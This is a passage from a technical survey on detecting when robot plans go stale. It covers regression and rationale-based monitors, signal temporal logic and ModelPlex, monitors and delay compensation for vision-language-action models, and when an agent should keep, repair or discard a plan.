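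Many plans fix an order that the task doesn't require, and a monitor that tests only this order gives needless alarms. Suppose a robot plans to fetch a letter and then a parcel, and a colleague hands it the parcel first. The plan can't resume from the first step, because the parcel is no longer on its shelf, or from the second, because the robot doesn't have the letter yet. The monitor therefore triggers replanning, although the robot only has to fetch the letter. Muise and colleagues regress the goal through every order that the plan permits and compile the results into a single decision diagram. On standard test problems, their method was 2 to 17 times faster than monitoring one fixed order and up to 2.5 times more robust.

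### Facts behind the choices the planner rejected

All of these sets concern the chosen plan. But the planner may have chosen that plan only because some fact ruled out a better one, and that fact can change too. Suppose the door closer to the recipient was shut when the planner chose its route. No step of the plan mentions that door, so regression does not include it among the facts to check.

Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, therefore had the planner record the reasons for its decisions and monitor the facts behind them. Some of their monitors watch the facts that support the current plan, and others watch the facts that led the planner to reject an alternative. They cover three kinds of fact:

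- Preconditions that the planner could bring about by adding steps. If one that was true becomes false, the plan may need another step, and if one that was false becomes true, some steps may be unnecessary.
- Conditions outside the planner's control, such as clear weather for landing a helicopter. If fog closes in on Pittsburgh, the planner has to choose another destination, and if it lifts in Washington, a rejected plan becomes possible.
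- Conditions on every member of a group. A plan to load all the packages in Pittsburgh is incomplete as soon as another package arrives there.

These monitors run while the planner is still building its plan. Veloso and colleagues tested them on small artificial problems with solutions of up to 30 steps. When a shortcut opened up during planning, the planner with monitors switched to it and finished sooner. The planner saved less time when the shortcut appeared late, because it had already done much of the work. In another test, a condition became false and the planner had no way to restore it. Without monitors, the planner returned a plan that could not work.

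Alavi (2016), in *Rational-Based Visual Planning Monitors*, used the same idea to direct the vision system of a humanoid robot. In one simulated problem, the robot has to pick up a burning block, but the fire extinguisher is in a box under a tower of other blocks, so the planner starts to work out how to take the tower apart. If the fire goes out while it is planning, a monitor that checks only whether the block is burning sends the planner back to the point where it decided to fetch the extinguisher. The new plan is just to pick up the block.

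Watching rejected alternatives makes the list of facts longer, and each check takes time. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* treats the choice of what to check as a decision problem. A check is worthwhile only if its result could change the plan. Suppose looking back at the door takes the robot 2 seconds and would save it 30 seconds if the door had shut. If there is a 10% chance that the door has shut, looking saves 3 seconds on average, which is more than the 2 seconds it takes. If the chance is 5%, looking saves only 1.5 seconds on average and isn't worthwhile. To calculate this properly, the designer must know beforehand how likely each precondition is to fail, how bad a failed attempt would be and how good the best alternative plan would be, and few designers know all of these.

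### Whether the plan is still the best one

Fritz and McIlraith also check whether the current plan is still optimal. Robot soccer motivated their work, since the robots observe the field about ten times a second and must decide after each observation whether to replan.

The method relies on a planner that keeps a list of unfinished alternatives, each with an estimate that never exceeds its true total cost. The planner returns this list along with its plan, with a formula for the cost of each alternative in terms of the current state. Regression produces the formulas. After a change, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed fact.

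Fritz and McIlraith's example is a buyer who can get goods at either of two markets. Suppose the round trip to market 1 costs 10 and each item there costs 5, while the round trip to market 2 costs 30 and each item costs 3. For 8 items, market 1 is cheaper, at 50 against 54. If the order grows to 12 items, the plan to visit market 1 still works, but it costs 70 and market 2 would cost 66. A monitor that checks only whether the plan works would miss this. Prices at a market that neither the plan nor any alternative includes appear in no formula, so the monitor can ignore changes to them.

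The method was tested on 2,574 cases, each made by altering one fact or quantity in a shopping problem. The monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best in 1,785 cases and found that it no longer worked in 105. In the other 684, it called for replanning because an alternative looked cheaper, but in 340 of these the old plan turned out to be the best. False alarms therefore made up 43% of all 789 calls for replanning. They occur because the monitor compares a complete plan with estimates for unfinished ones, and a promising alternative can prove more expensive or impossible once the planner completes it. Even this many false alarms are acceptable because the check was on average 209 times faster than planning from scratch.

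The guarantee requires a planner that finds an optimal plan, which Borrajo and Veloso consider unrealistic for many robots. The 2007 method also starts only after planning has finished. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2009) extends the approach to changes that occur during planning. Its algorithm separates relevant changes from irrelevant ones and updates the search where necessary.

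### How often a disturbed plan survives

Regression becomes harder when actions depend on facts that follow from other facts. For example, whether room B is reachable depends on which doors are open. Planners express these dependencies as axioms. If room B has two doors, the exact condition is "door 1 or door 2 is open", and with more rooms and doors such conditions soon become unmanageable.

Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, store one set of basic facts, such as "door 2 is open", that is enough to make a derived fact true. They find the set by leaving out one fact at a time and testing whether the plan step still works. The derived fact can be true without this set, so if door 2 shuts while door 1 is open, the monitor requests a new plan that the robot doesn't need.

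They then measured how often a plan survives an unexpected change. Each simulated run changed one basic variable at a randomly chosen step. A run counted as a recovery if the new state satisfied the stored set for any step of the plan, because execution could then continue from that step without replanning. They did 10,000 runs per problem in eight domains, five of which are shown here.

| Domain | Variables the plan didn't need, on average | Recovered, smallest problem | Recovered, largest problem |
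|---|---|---|---|
| PSR (restoring a power supply) | 25% | 71.6% | 18.9% |
| Miconic (a lift with passengers) | 49% | 67.3% | 48.3% |
| Labyrinth (a maze with moving parts) | 31% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| Optical Telegraphs (a message protocol) | 73% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Sokoban (pushing crates on a grid) | 0% | 0.25% | 0.24% |

Much of the variation between domains comes from how each one describes the world. The first Sokoban problem has only three basic variables, and axioms derive the other 70. The basic variables are presumably the positions of the player and the crates, and randomly moving any of them disrupts nearly everything that follows. In Miconic, about half of the variables were irrelevant to the plan, so many changes were harmless.

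The share of unneeded variables doesn't explain all the results, since PSR and Optical Telegraphs show the opposite pattern. Recovery also depends on which variables are disturbed. In these runs, the program picked variables with many possible values more often, which lowered recovery in Optical Telegraphs by 25% on average compared with picking all variables equally often.

Little and Muise conclude that the monitor avoided replanning roughly half of the time. That is generous for the smallest problems, where only PSR and Miconic passed 50%, and for the largest, where no domain did. A low rate doesn't mean that the monitor is bad, because a new plan is probably the right response to some changes, such as somebody moving a crate in Sokoban. Both broken plans and false alarms from the simplified sets lower the rate, so it measures how fragile the plans are more than how accurate the monitor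 is.

### Distances, speeds and other continuous quantities

Some facts a plan depends on are quantities, such as a robot's distance from a person, rather than true-or-false conditions, such as whether a door is open. Signal temporal logic, which grew out of work by Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic in 2004, expresses requirements on such quantities over time, for example "for the next 10 seconds, stay more than 0.5 metres from any person". It gives both a yes-or-no answer and a margin, which is positive if the requirement holds and negative if it doesn't.

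For this requirement, the margin at each moment is the distance minus 0.5, and the margin for the whole period is the smallest of these values. If the distance falls from 2 metres to 1.2 and then 0.8, the margin is 0.3 metres. If a requirement only has to hold at some point in the next 10 seconds, its margin is the largest value instead. When two requirements are joined by "and", the combined margin is the smaller of the two, and when they are joined by "or", it is the larger. Before combining margins for different quantities, such as distance and battery charge, the designer has to put them on a common scale, or the result will depend on the choice of units.

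The margin gives earlier warning than a yes-or-no check. If it is 0.3 metres and shrinking by 0.2 metres per second, it will reach zero in about 1.5 seconds at that rate. The margin also allows for sensor error. If the distance reading is never off by more than 0.2 metres, a margin of 0.3 metres is still safe. But a requirement about the next 10 seconds depends on future readings, so a monitor must wait for them or predict them. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) describes a system whose planner and monitor share one description of the world, which includes temporal requirements of this general kind.

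An acceptable margin now doesn't guarantee safety a moment later, because later safety depends on how the robot moves. Engineers can prove that a controller is safe for a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, but *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that such a proof covers the real machine only as far as the model fits it. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, automatically derives a runtime check from the model used in the proof, along with a proof that the check is correct. The monitor takes two successive measurements and tests whether the model allows the change between them. If it doesn't, the safety proof no longer applies and the system should switch to its fallback.

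Suppose the proof assumes that the brakes slow a vehicle by at least 6 m/s². A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s should then slow to 9.4 m/s or less after a tenth of a second of full braking. If the monitor measures 9.6 m/s, the actual deceleration is only 4 m/s², perhaps because the floor is wet, and the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop instead of 8.3. The distance to the nearest person may still look ample at that moment. Speed readings contain errors, so the check must allow for them to avoid false alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors don't reveal the full state.

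In this example, nobody had to list "the floor is dry" as an assumption, because the wet floor could be detected from the vehicle's motion. But it could be detected only once the vehicle was braking, which may be too late. Neither regression nor ModelPlex would detect the technician on the ladder, because the robot moves exactly as its model predicts and every fact recorded in its plan is still true.

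## How can staleness be detected when the planner is a learned model that states no assumptions?

The monitors described so far use action descriptions or a mathematical model of how the robot moves, but the planners in many newer robots supply neither. One such planner is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and the robot's joint positions, and returns motor commands. Engineers usually start from a model that already relates images to text and train it further on recordings of people controlling robots as they do tasks.

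If a VLA controlled the delivery robot's gripper, its plan for picking up the parcel would be a list of numbers, each a small movement. The movements work only if the parcel stays where it was, but the list doesn't include that assumption, so regression has no preconditions to work back from. A monitor for this kind of planner can instead learn what normally happens after each action and raise an alarm when something else happens.

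### Why an action chunk is already old when it arrives

A VLA is usually too slow to compute each movement individually, so it returns an action chunk, a short run of actions that the robot carries out before it queries the model again. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) measures the delay in control steps, calculated as the model's computing time divided by the time per action, rounded down. At 50 actions per second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds. Estimates for the VLA π0 range from 0 steps with a datacentre processor beside the robot to 13 steps with a cloud server on a slow mobile connection. A smaller model, SmolVLA, took 405 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, which would be 20 steps at this rate.

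Suppose the camera takes an image at step 100 and a chunk of 50 actions based on it arrives at step 113. The first 13 actions were for steps that have already passed, so the robot skips them and starts with the fourteenth, when the image is a quarter of a second old. By the last action, at step 149, the image is almost a second old.

Shorter chunks stay fresher but need more calls to the model. *VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with π0.5, a successor to π0, on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. When the arm carried out 10 actions per call, it succeeded in 64.5% of episodes and needed about 20 calls per episode. With 50 actions per call, it succeeded in 48.7% and needed about 5 calls.

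A long chunk can fail even if nobody touches the scene. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Switch* that errors within a chunk peak where the robot changes from one part of a task to the next, such as from approaching an object to grasping it, and that the peaks grow with chunk length. Most of the simulated tests below therefore measure how well a monitor catches the robot's own mistakes. Changes made by somebody else, which are staleness in the strict sense, are much rarer in these tests.

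### Comparing expected and observed change

VLA-Corrector monitors an existing VLA without altering it. It uses the VLA's image encoder to turn each camera image into a list of numbers. A separate network with about 40 million parameters, the predictor, predicts from the current list and the action under way how the list will change over the next few steps. Pan and colleagues train the predictor on demonstrations of the tasks, so it learns the changes that normally follow each action. Because it predicts only the change, the parts of the scene that stay still matter less.

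A few steps later, the monitor encodes a new image and calculates the change that actually took place. If u is the predicted change and v the observed one, the mismatch score is one minus their cosine similarity:

E = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 0 if the two changes point in the same direction, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, one that rises with the gripper and one that rises with the parcel. When the robot lifts the parcel, the predicted change is (1, 1). If the parcel slips and only the gripper rises, the observed change is (1, 0), so the cosine similarity is 0.71 and the score is 0.29.

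Cosine similarity ignores the size of a change. If gripper and parcel both rise half as far as predicted, the observed change is (0.5, 0.5) and the score is 0, so on its own the score would miss an arm that moves in the right direction but too slowly. When almost nothing in the image moves, small image errors can determine the direction of the measured change, and the score may jump even though nothing is wrong.

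VLA-Corrector recalculates its two thresholds from the last 15 scores. It uses their median and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a score from the median. A few extreme scores have little effect on either measure. The upper threshold is the median plus 3 MAD, and the lower threshold is the median plus 2 MAD. With a median of 0.10 and a MAD of 0.02, the thresholds are 0.16 and 0.14.

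The monitor then uses a counter to check whether the mismatch is lasting. Each score above 0.16 adds one to the counter, a score below 0.14 resets it to zero, and a score in between leaves it unchanged. When the counter reaches five, the monitor invalidates the chunk by deleting every action still in the queue and calls the VLA for a new chunk.

On a robot that carries out 10 actions per second, the fifth high score comes at least 0.4 seconds after the first. Computing the new chunk takes another 0.24 seconds. The check takes 27 milliseconds and runs while the arm moves. On a real arm, it met its 100-millisecond deadline in all 500 measured steps.

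A VLA called from a disturbed position may return actions that leave the robot stuck there. VLA-Corrector therefore guides the first call after an alarm. Its predictor estimates what visual change the first new action would cause. While the VLA is still generating the chunk, VLA-Corrector adjusts it towards a change that would bring the robot back on course. This adds about 11 milliseconds to that call.

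The moving threshold is based on the median of the robot's recent scores, so a sudden slip stands out. But if the arm drifts off course gradually, the median rises with the scores and the monitor may not raise an alarm.

Unlike regression, the score measures only how surprising a change is, not whether it matters to the plan. The technician on the ladder might trigger an alarm, but so might a colleague who walks past in the background. Changes outside the camera's view, such as the recipient going home, still go unnoticed.

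### How much VLA-Corrector helps

The largest test used RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 5,000 episodes per method. Monitoring takes computing time, so Pan and colleagues included a version without a monitor that uses about the same amount of time on more frequent calls.

| Method | Success (95% interval) | Calls per episode | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
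| No monitor, 50 actions per call | 65.4% (64.1–66.7) | 5.74 | 8.10 ms |
| No monitor, 30 actions per call | 69.4% (68.1–70.7) | 9.41 | 9.98 ms |
| VLA-Corrector, up to 50 actions per call | 73.1% (71.9–74.3) | 6.88 | 10.02 ms |

Using the extra time for shorter chunks gains 4.0 of the 7.7 points between the first and last rows. The remaining 3.7 points are the better measure of what the monitor and its guidance contribute.

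The results on MetaWorld are less clear, because *VLA-Corrector* reports two different success rates for π0.5 that appear to measure the same thing. The rate is 64.35% in the main comparison and the tests of individual components, but 58.7% in a comparison of chunk lengths and a test of predictors trained on other data. Both figures are averages over the same four difficulty groups and have the same baseline of 48.7%.

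Pan and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their test of how much training data the predictor needs gives a third figure, 54.3% with all the data. For SmolVLA, the main comparison instead gives the lower figure, 66.65% versus 73.0% in the comparison of chunk lengths, both from a baseline of 61.9%. The monitor improved on the baseline in all of these tests, but for π0.5 the gain could be anywhere from about 6 to 16 points.

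The component tests measured the effects of stopping and guidance separately. Deleting the queue and calling the VLA again without guidance raised success from 48.7% to 60.35%, and adding guidance raised it to 64.35%. Pan and colleagues also found that 83.7% of interruptions fell in phases they had marked as critical, such as grasping and alignment, but we can't tell how selective the monitor was without knowing what share of the time those phases take up.

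Trials on a real arm come closer to testing staleness in the strict sense, because in three of the nine tasks an experimenter moved the object or its target while the robot was working. With monitoring, success in those tasks rose from 40.0% to 68.3%, with 60 trials per method. In ordinary pick-and-place tasks it rose from 70.0% to 78.3%, which could be chance with so few trials. The monitored robot still failed in nearly a third of the disturbed trials, typically because the object had been moved out of reach, the gripper was already in an awkward position, or the gripper hid the object from the camera.

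### How many false alarms are too many

A monitor that checks frequently can raise many false alarms even if each check is rarely wrong. At 20 checks per second, it makes 72,000 checks an hour. If just 0.1% of them are false alarms, that is 72 an hour.

The time lost to those alarms depends on how long the planner takes to run. 72 needless calls an hour take up 18 seconds with a VLA that runs in a quarter of a second, but 48 minutes with the delivery robot's 40-second planner. A monitor that works well with a fast VLA may therefore be useless with a slow planner.

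Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only after three bad readings in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion. The expected rate of false alarms falls from 72 an hour to one in about 14,000 hours, or 19 months of continuous operation. Waiting for the two extra checks delays each alarm by 0.1 seconds.

Real errors are rarely independent. Sun glare on the lens in one image will probably still be there 50 milliseconds later. Suppose 0.1% of readings are still wrong overall, but after each wrong reading there is a 50% chance that the next one is wrong too. The 72 wrong readings an hour then fall into 36 runs, and a quarter of these last three readings or more. That makes nine false alarms an hour, which is far fewer than 72 but over 100,000 times the rate for independent errors.

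VLA-Corrector's scores are probably correlated in this way. Its predictors are labelled "k10", which suggests that each score covers ten steps. If so, neighbouring scores share nine steps, and one odd movement in the image can affect several scores in a row.

Waiting for repeated readings also delays real alarms, as it did for the drone that needed two or three looks at a pole. A detector that notices a real change in 90% of checks needs 3.7 checks on average to get three positive readings in a row. One that notices it in half of the checks needs 14, or 0.7 seconds. (This again assumes independent errors.)

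### Setting the threshold on normal runs

Engineers can also control false alarms by calibrating the threshold on runs in which nothing went wrong. They might record 99 such runs, note the highest score in each, and use the fifth highest of these scores as the threshold. If the next normal run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 runs. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the top five and exceeding the threshold.

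This method counts whole runs instead of single checks, so correlated errors within a run don't invalidate it. AESOP also relies on data from normal operation, comparing a numerical summary of the robot's current observation with summaries of that data.

The 5% limit applies only to false alarms. The engineer can't estimate how many real problems the monitor will catch without having recorded any. A threshold high enough to pass nearly all normal runs might also pass a run with a dropped parcel.

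The limit also no longer holds when conditions change. If the engineer records the 99 runs in daylight and the robot works at night, the score may exceed the threshold on every run, or the darker images may hide real problems. Recording new runs restores the limit, but only for conditions the engineer thought to include.

A moving threshold like VLA-Corrector's can adapt if new lighting raises all the scores by a similar amount, but it can't compensate for a poor predictor. Pan and colleagues tested a predictor on MetaWorld after training it on demonstrations from LIBERO, a different set of simulated tasks. The predictor raised success from 48.7% to 51.8%, while one trained on MetaWorld itself reached 58.7%.

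### Comparing actions instead of images

A monitor can also compute what the robot should do now and compare that with the next action in the queue. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a VLA that returns 64 actions at a time, along with an internal summary of the task and the scene. At each check, a small network computes an action from this summary and the latest image. The monitor adds up the differences between this action and the queued one and scales the total to lie between 0 and 1. If the result exceeds 0.2, the monitor deletes the remaining actions and calls the VLA again. A check takes 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.37 seconds for a call to the VLA.

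The monitor raised the average success rate across three groups of LIBERO tasks from 79.5% to 90.9%. Generating a new chunk after every 8 actions gave a 96.0% success rate but took 15.9 seconds of computing per episode instead of 8.8. Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it on one of the groups.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No monitor, new chunk after 8 actions | 93.0% |
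| No monitor, all 64 actions carried out | 68.0% |
| Full monitor, with replanning | 83.0% |
| Monitor without the VLA's summary | 73.7% |
| Monitor without the current image | 63.7% |
| Small network's own actions, no replanning | 15.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the last row that checking alone is not enough once a plan has become invalid. That is true, but this version did not test detection on its own, because after the first call to the VLA the robot carried out the small network's actions instead of the queued ones. If a monitor only raised alarms while the robot finished each chunk, the robot would behave as it does without a monitor and succeed 68.0% of the time. The 15.5% success rate shows that a network can be accurate enough to judge when an action no longer fits but far too inaccurate to control the robot. A designer should therefore hesitate to use the checking network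 as a fallback.

Without the current image, the monitor did worse than no monitor. It replanned more often, after 13 steps on average instead of 37, but its alarms came at the wrong moments. The threshold mattered less, within limits. Halving it to 0.1 left the success rate almost unchanged at 83.1%, while doubling it to 0.4 lowered the rate to 77.4%.

Some newer planners, called world action models, predict future images along with their actions, which gives a monitor an explicit expectation to check. The verifier in *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) uses the latest real image, the predicted images and the remaining actions to estimate whether those actions are still valid. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) compares real and predicted images at fixed points in the action chunk. A simple measure of image distance was inadequate, so the paper's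 verifier learns to account for where the images differ, how much movement the actions command and how the mismatch develops.

### Compensating for a known delay

Monitors react after something has gone wrong. If engineers know roughly how long the model takes, they can also adjust its actions for the delay in advance. This matters most with asynchronous inference, in which the robot carries on with its old chunk while the model computes the next one. Without any adjustment, the new chunk may start with a jerk, because the model computed it without regard to what the robot would do in the meantime. Agouzoul compares four remedies:

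- Real-time chunking treats the actions that the robot will carry out during the delay as fixed, and has the model fill in the rest of the new chunk so that it continues them smoothly. It needs no retraining but made each call about 16% slower.
- Training with simulated delay has a similar aim. During training, the model receives the first few actions of a chunk and learns to supply the rest. This adds no computing time when the robot is running.
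- VLASH predicts the robot's future state by adding the movements it has already committed to. If the gripper is at 10 centimetres and will move 1 centimetre in each of the next five steps, the model plans from 15 centimetres. It still uses the old image.
- A2C2 corrects every step. A small network takes the latest image and the queued action and adds a correction just before the robot carries out the action. One correction takes about 7 milliseconds.

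Agouzoul tested all four with SmolVLA on 40 LIBERO tasks. The success rates below are approximate. A delay of 20 steps is 0.4 seconds at 50 actions per second.

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training with simulated delays of up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained for delays of up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
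| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Real-time chunking performed best at delays of up to 2 steps, and A2C2 performed best from 4 steps on. A2C2 also performed best at nearly all delays on Kinetix, a set of simpler two-dimensional physics tasks. At a delay of 8 steps on Kinetix, it stayed above 90% while the uncompensated model fell below 40%.

VLASH's steady result on LIBERO is an upper limit, because Agouzoul gave it the true future state of the robot instead of a prediction. All these tests were simulations with a fixed delay, but delays over a real network vary.

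Other comparisons rank the methods differently. In *JEPA-Tuner*, Qu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on LIBERO with a delay of 15 steps. The success rate was 32.4% with no compensation, 31.1% with real-time chunking, 34.6% with simulated delay in training and 22.2% with VLASH. Their own method, which predicts both the robot's state and the model's internal summary of the scene, had a success rate of 58.2%, compared with 95.8% at a delay of 5 steps.

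A2C2 has also done badly on real robots. In *Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it scored 40.0% over six tasks and SmolVLA scored 65.0%, though with only 10 trials per task. Choosing a method from any one of these rankings would be unwise.

### What compensation can't foresee

The state of the world when a chunk arrives depends on its state when the camera took the image, what the robot has done since, and everything else that has happened. The first two are known when the model starts computing. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second will travel 8 centimetres during a 0.4-second delay, and compensation can allow for that almost exactly. But if somebody moves the bowl 8 centimetres in that time, neither the old image nor the list of committed actions will show it.

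Compensation can even make the robot slower to respond to such an event. Successive actions tend to be similar, so a model that receives the previous actions can do well in training by continuing them and making little use of the image. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes this shortcut and counters it by letting the model use the previous actions only when generating the first new ones, so that it has to generate the later ones from the image and the instruction. Qu and colleagues suspect the same bias behind some of their results. On two real robots, training with simulated delay gave smoother transitions between chunks than their own method in all eight test conditions but succeeded less often in six of them.

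Yan and colleagues split a vision-language-action model (VLA) into a slow part that interprets images and instructions and a fast part that produces actions. They train the fast part on interpretations up to about a second old. The complete model ran 3.4 times per second and the fast part 35.6 times, and success on real robots rose from 78.3% to 93.3%. The fast part responds to the robot's joint positions at every step, but a change in an object's position still reaches it only through the slow part.

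A2C2 is a partial exception because it uses the latest image at every step. It can shift the gripper a little if the bowl has moved slightly, but if somebody has taken the bowl away, the robot needs a new plan.

Compensation and monitoring can be used together. Pan and colleagues compared them on MetaWorld, with 2,500 episodes per method and similar numbers of calls. Real-time chunking, with a new chunk at regular intervals, succeeded in 61.3% of episodes. Replanning when the monitor raised an alarm succeeded in 62.4%, and adding guidance raised this to 67.1%. The 1.1-point difference between replanning at regular intervals and replanning on an alarm is within the margin of error, so almost all of the gain in these simulations came from guidance.

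The timing of a new plan should matter more when something unexpected happens. Pan and colleagues calculate that, with the same number of calls, real-time chunking would replace the old actions 0.3 to 2.9 seconds after a disturbance, depending on when in the cycle the disturbance occurred. The monitor would stop the old actions after about 0.4 seconds. Real-time chunking could replace them within 0.6 seconds by requesting a new chunk every three steps, but that would take almost nine times as many calls.

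## When should an agent keep, repair or discard a plan that has been called into question?

After a monitor raises an alarm, the delivery robot can carry on with its plan, change the part that no longer works, or discard the plan and wait 40 seconds for a new one. If it never reconsiders, it will drive to room B for a parcel that somebody has already taken, but if it reconsiders at every small change, it will spend the day planning instead of delivering. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Georgeff, 2013) describes this as a balance between commitment, which keeps an agent's behaviour stable, and reconsideration, which lets it react. The world keeps changing while a real agent deliberates, whereas classical decision theory assumes an agent that can weigh every option before it acts.

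### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid. Holes appear at random places and vanish after a while, and the agent scores points by reaching them in time. Its effectiveness is its score divided by the highest possible score.

The agents differed mainly in how many steps of a plan they carried out before reconsidering it. A cautious agent reconsidered after every step, and a bold agent only at the end of its plan. Kinny and Georgeff also varied how long planning took and the speed of the world relative to the agent. At a speed ratio of 10, the world's clock ticks ten times for each tick of the agent's.

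Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they gave up hopeless plans sooner and noticed new opportunities. Bold agents also had the advantage when planning took longer. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered early only after certain events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for, and these did better than agents that committed blindly.

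A simple calculation shows why all of this matters. Suppose the agent's target is always ten steps away, and when a hole vanishes, another appears at the same distance. The bold agent finds out only on arrival that its hole has gone. The cautious agent notices at once, but makes a new plan before every step. A third agent also notices at once and replans only when its hole vanishes. With the formulas used earlier for the average wait for a valid plan, the average time to reach a hole, measured in steps, is:

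| Agent | Plan takes 0.1 steps, holes last 100 | Plan takes 0.1 steps, holes last 10 | Plan takes 2 steps, holes last 100 | Plan takes 2 steps, holes last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 11.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 39.8 |
| Cautious | 11.6 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 190.9 |
| Replans only when its hole vanishes | 10.6 | 17.5 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

The cautious agent beats the bold one only when planning takes little time and the world changes quickly. When making a plan takes as long as two steps, the cautious agent spends two thirds of its time planning. It reaches about three quarters of the holes in time if they last 100 steps on average, but only about one in twenty if they last 10. The third agent does best throughout, but in the calculation its monitor takes no time and never makes a mistake. The calculation also leaves out new holes that appear closer by, and including them would help the cautious agent.

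No fixed policy for reconsidering plans is best in every environment, so Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge built agents that choose when to reconsider. Ideally, an agent would deliberate exactly when doing so would change its plan, but it can't determine this without deliberating. Their agents therefore treat deliberation as another possible action and compare its expected benefit, allowing for the time it takes, with that of the next step in the current plan. In their Tileworld experiments, these agents did better than agents with a fixed policy.

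### Weighing a new plan against the cost of thinking

The comparison can be written as a rule. The agent should reconsider when

p × G > C

where p is the probability that the plan is stale, G is what a new plan would gain if it is, and C is the cost of thinking. Cognitive scientists have proposed that people decide whether to deliberate in much the same way, as Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, point out.

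Suppose somebody moves the parcel out of room B on 5% of the delivery robot's trips. The robot's monitor looks for people carrying parcels in the corridor. It raises an alarm on 90% of the trips on which the parcel has gone and on 10% of the others. In 1,000 trips, that makes 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so after an alarm there is a 32% chance that the parcel has gone. If it has, a new plan would save the robot 120 seconds, so the expected saving is 39 seconds. Planning takes 40 seconds, so the robot should keep its current plan.

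A second alarm changes the decision if its errors are independent of the first one's, because the probability then rises to 81% and the expected gain to 97 seconds. If the same colleague with the same box set off both alarms, the second adds almost no information.

The break-even probability is C divided by G, which is one third here. With a planner that takes a quarter of a second, it would be 0.2%, so a robot with a fast VLA can reasonably discard an action chunk on weak evidence. C also falls if the robot can keep driving while the planner works. If planning then delays the robot by only 5 seconds, an alarm is worth acting on once the probability reaches about 4%.

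The gain is harder to estimate because the agent has not seen the new plan, which may also be out of date before it is ready. If there is a 70% chance that it will still be valid, the expected saving falls from 120 seconds to 84 and the break-even probability rises to 48%. If the recipient has gone home, the old plan is certain to fail, but no new plan would deliver the parcel either, so the robot should drop the goal instead of planning again. The rule also doesn't apply in emergencies, when the reactive layer has to start a fallback first.

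Labiosa and Hanna have the agent learn the choice through trial and error, which avoids estimating these quantities. At each decision point, their agent either takes one step with a quick learned policy or spends time computing a short, medium or long plan. Its inputs are how uncertain the quick policy is, how far away the goal is, and how both have changed recently. In all five simulated tasks, it reached the goal sooner than any fixed policy did. On a robot-arm task, planning and acting together took 12.2 units of time, compared with 30.0 for the best fixed policy. On a navigation task, the times were much closer, at 39.6 and 41.2.

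The agent planned less often when the penalty for planning was higher, as the rule predicts. It also planned less when its movements became unreliable. When Labiosa and Hanna added a small random error to each action, the share of quick steps rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. Although the experiments show when a plan is worth making, they don't show when to abandon one, because the agent always carried out its plans to the end and the world did not change while it planned.

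### Repairing a plan or starting afresh

If the agent decides to replan, it can repair the old plan or start from scratch. Repair seems to take less work. If somebody locks the door of room B while the robot is inside, only the step "return through door" fails, and the robot could replace it with "leave by the side door" and keep the hand-over as it is.

Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse Versus Plan Generation*, showed that changing an old plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch. If the planner must also keep as much of the old plan as possible, the problem can be strictly harder, because the planner has to establish that no other working plan keeps more of the old steps. In a building with many doors, for example, a robot might find some way out quickly but need much longer to find the one that changes its plan least.

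Typical performance can differ from the worst case. *Plan Stability* (Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina, 2006) compared repair with planning afresh on standard planning problems, using a planner that could either start from the old plan or ignore it. It measured stability by counting the actions that appear in the old plan or the new one but not both. Replacing the locked door with the side door gives a difference of two, because one action is removed and another is added. Repair produced more stable plans and was usually faster. This is compatible with the worst-case result because the repair program did not have to prove that its changes were the smallest possible.

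Keeping a plan stable is valuable in itself when other people or machines rely on it. If the recipient is already waiting at the hand-over point, it isn't worth changing the location to save the robot five seconds. But repair preserves the old plan's weaknesses, which is why Borrajo and Veloso's repaired plans were slightly longer than new ones. Repair therefore suits a local fault, such as one locked door. If the fault affects most of the remaining steps, repair can keep little of the old plan. Since neither approach is always faster, a system can also try repair for a few seconds, then plan from scratch if it hasn't found a solution.

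### How to stop following a plan

A complete procedure for invalidating a plan has six parts:

1. Stamp each plan with a number and with the snapshot it is based on, meaning the time of the observation and, where the planner supplies them, the plan's assumptions.
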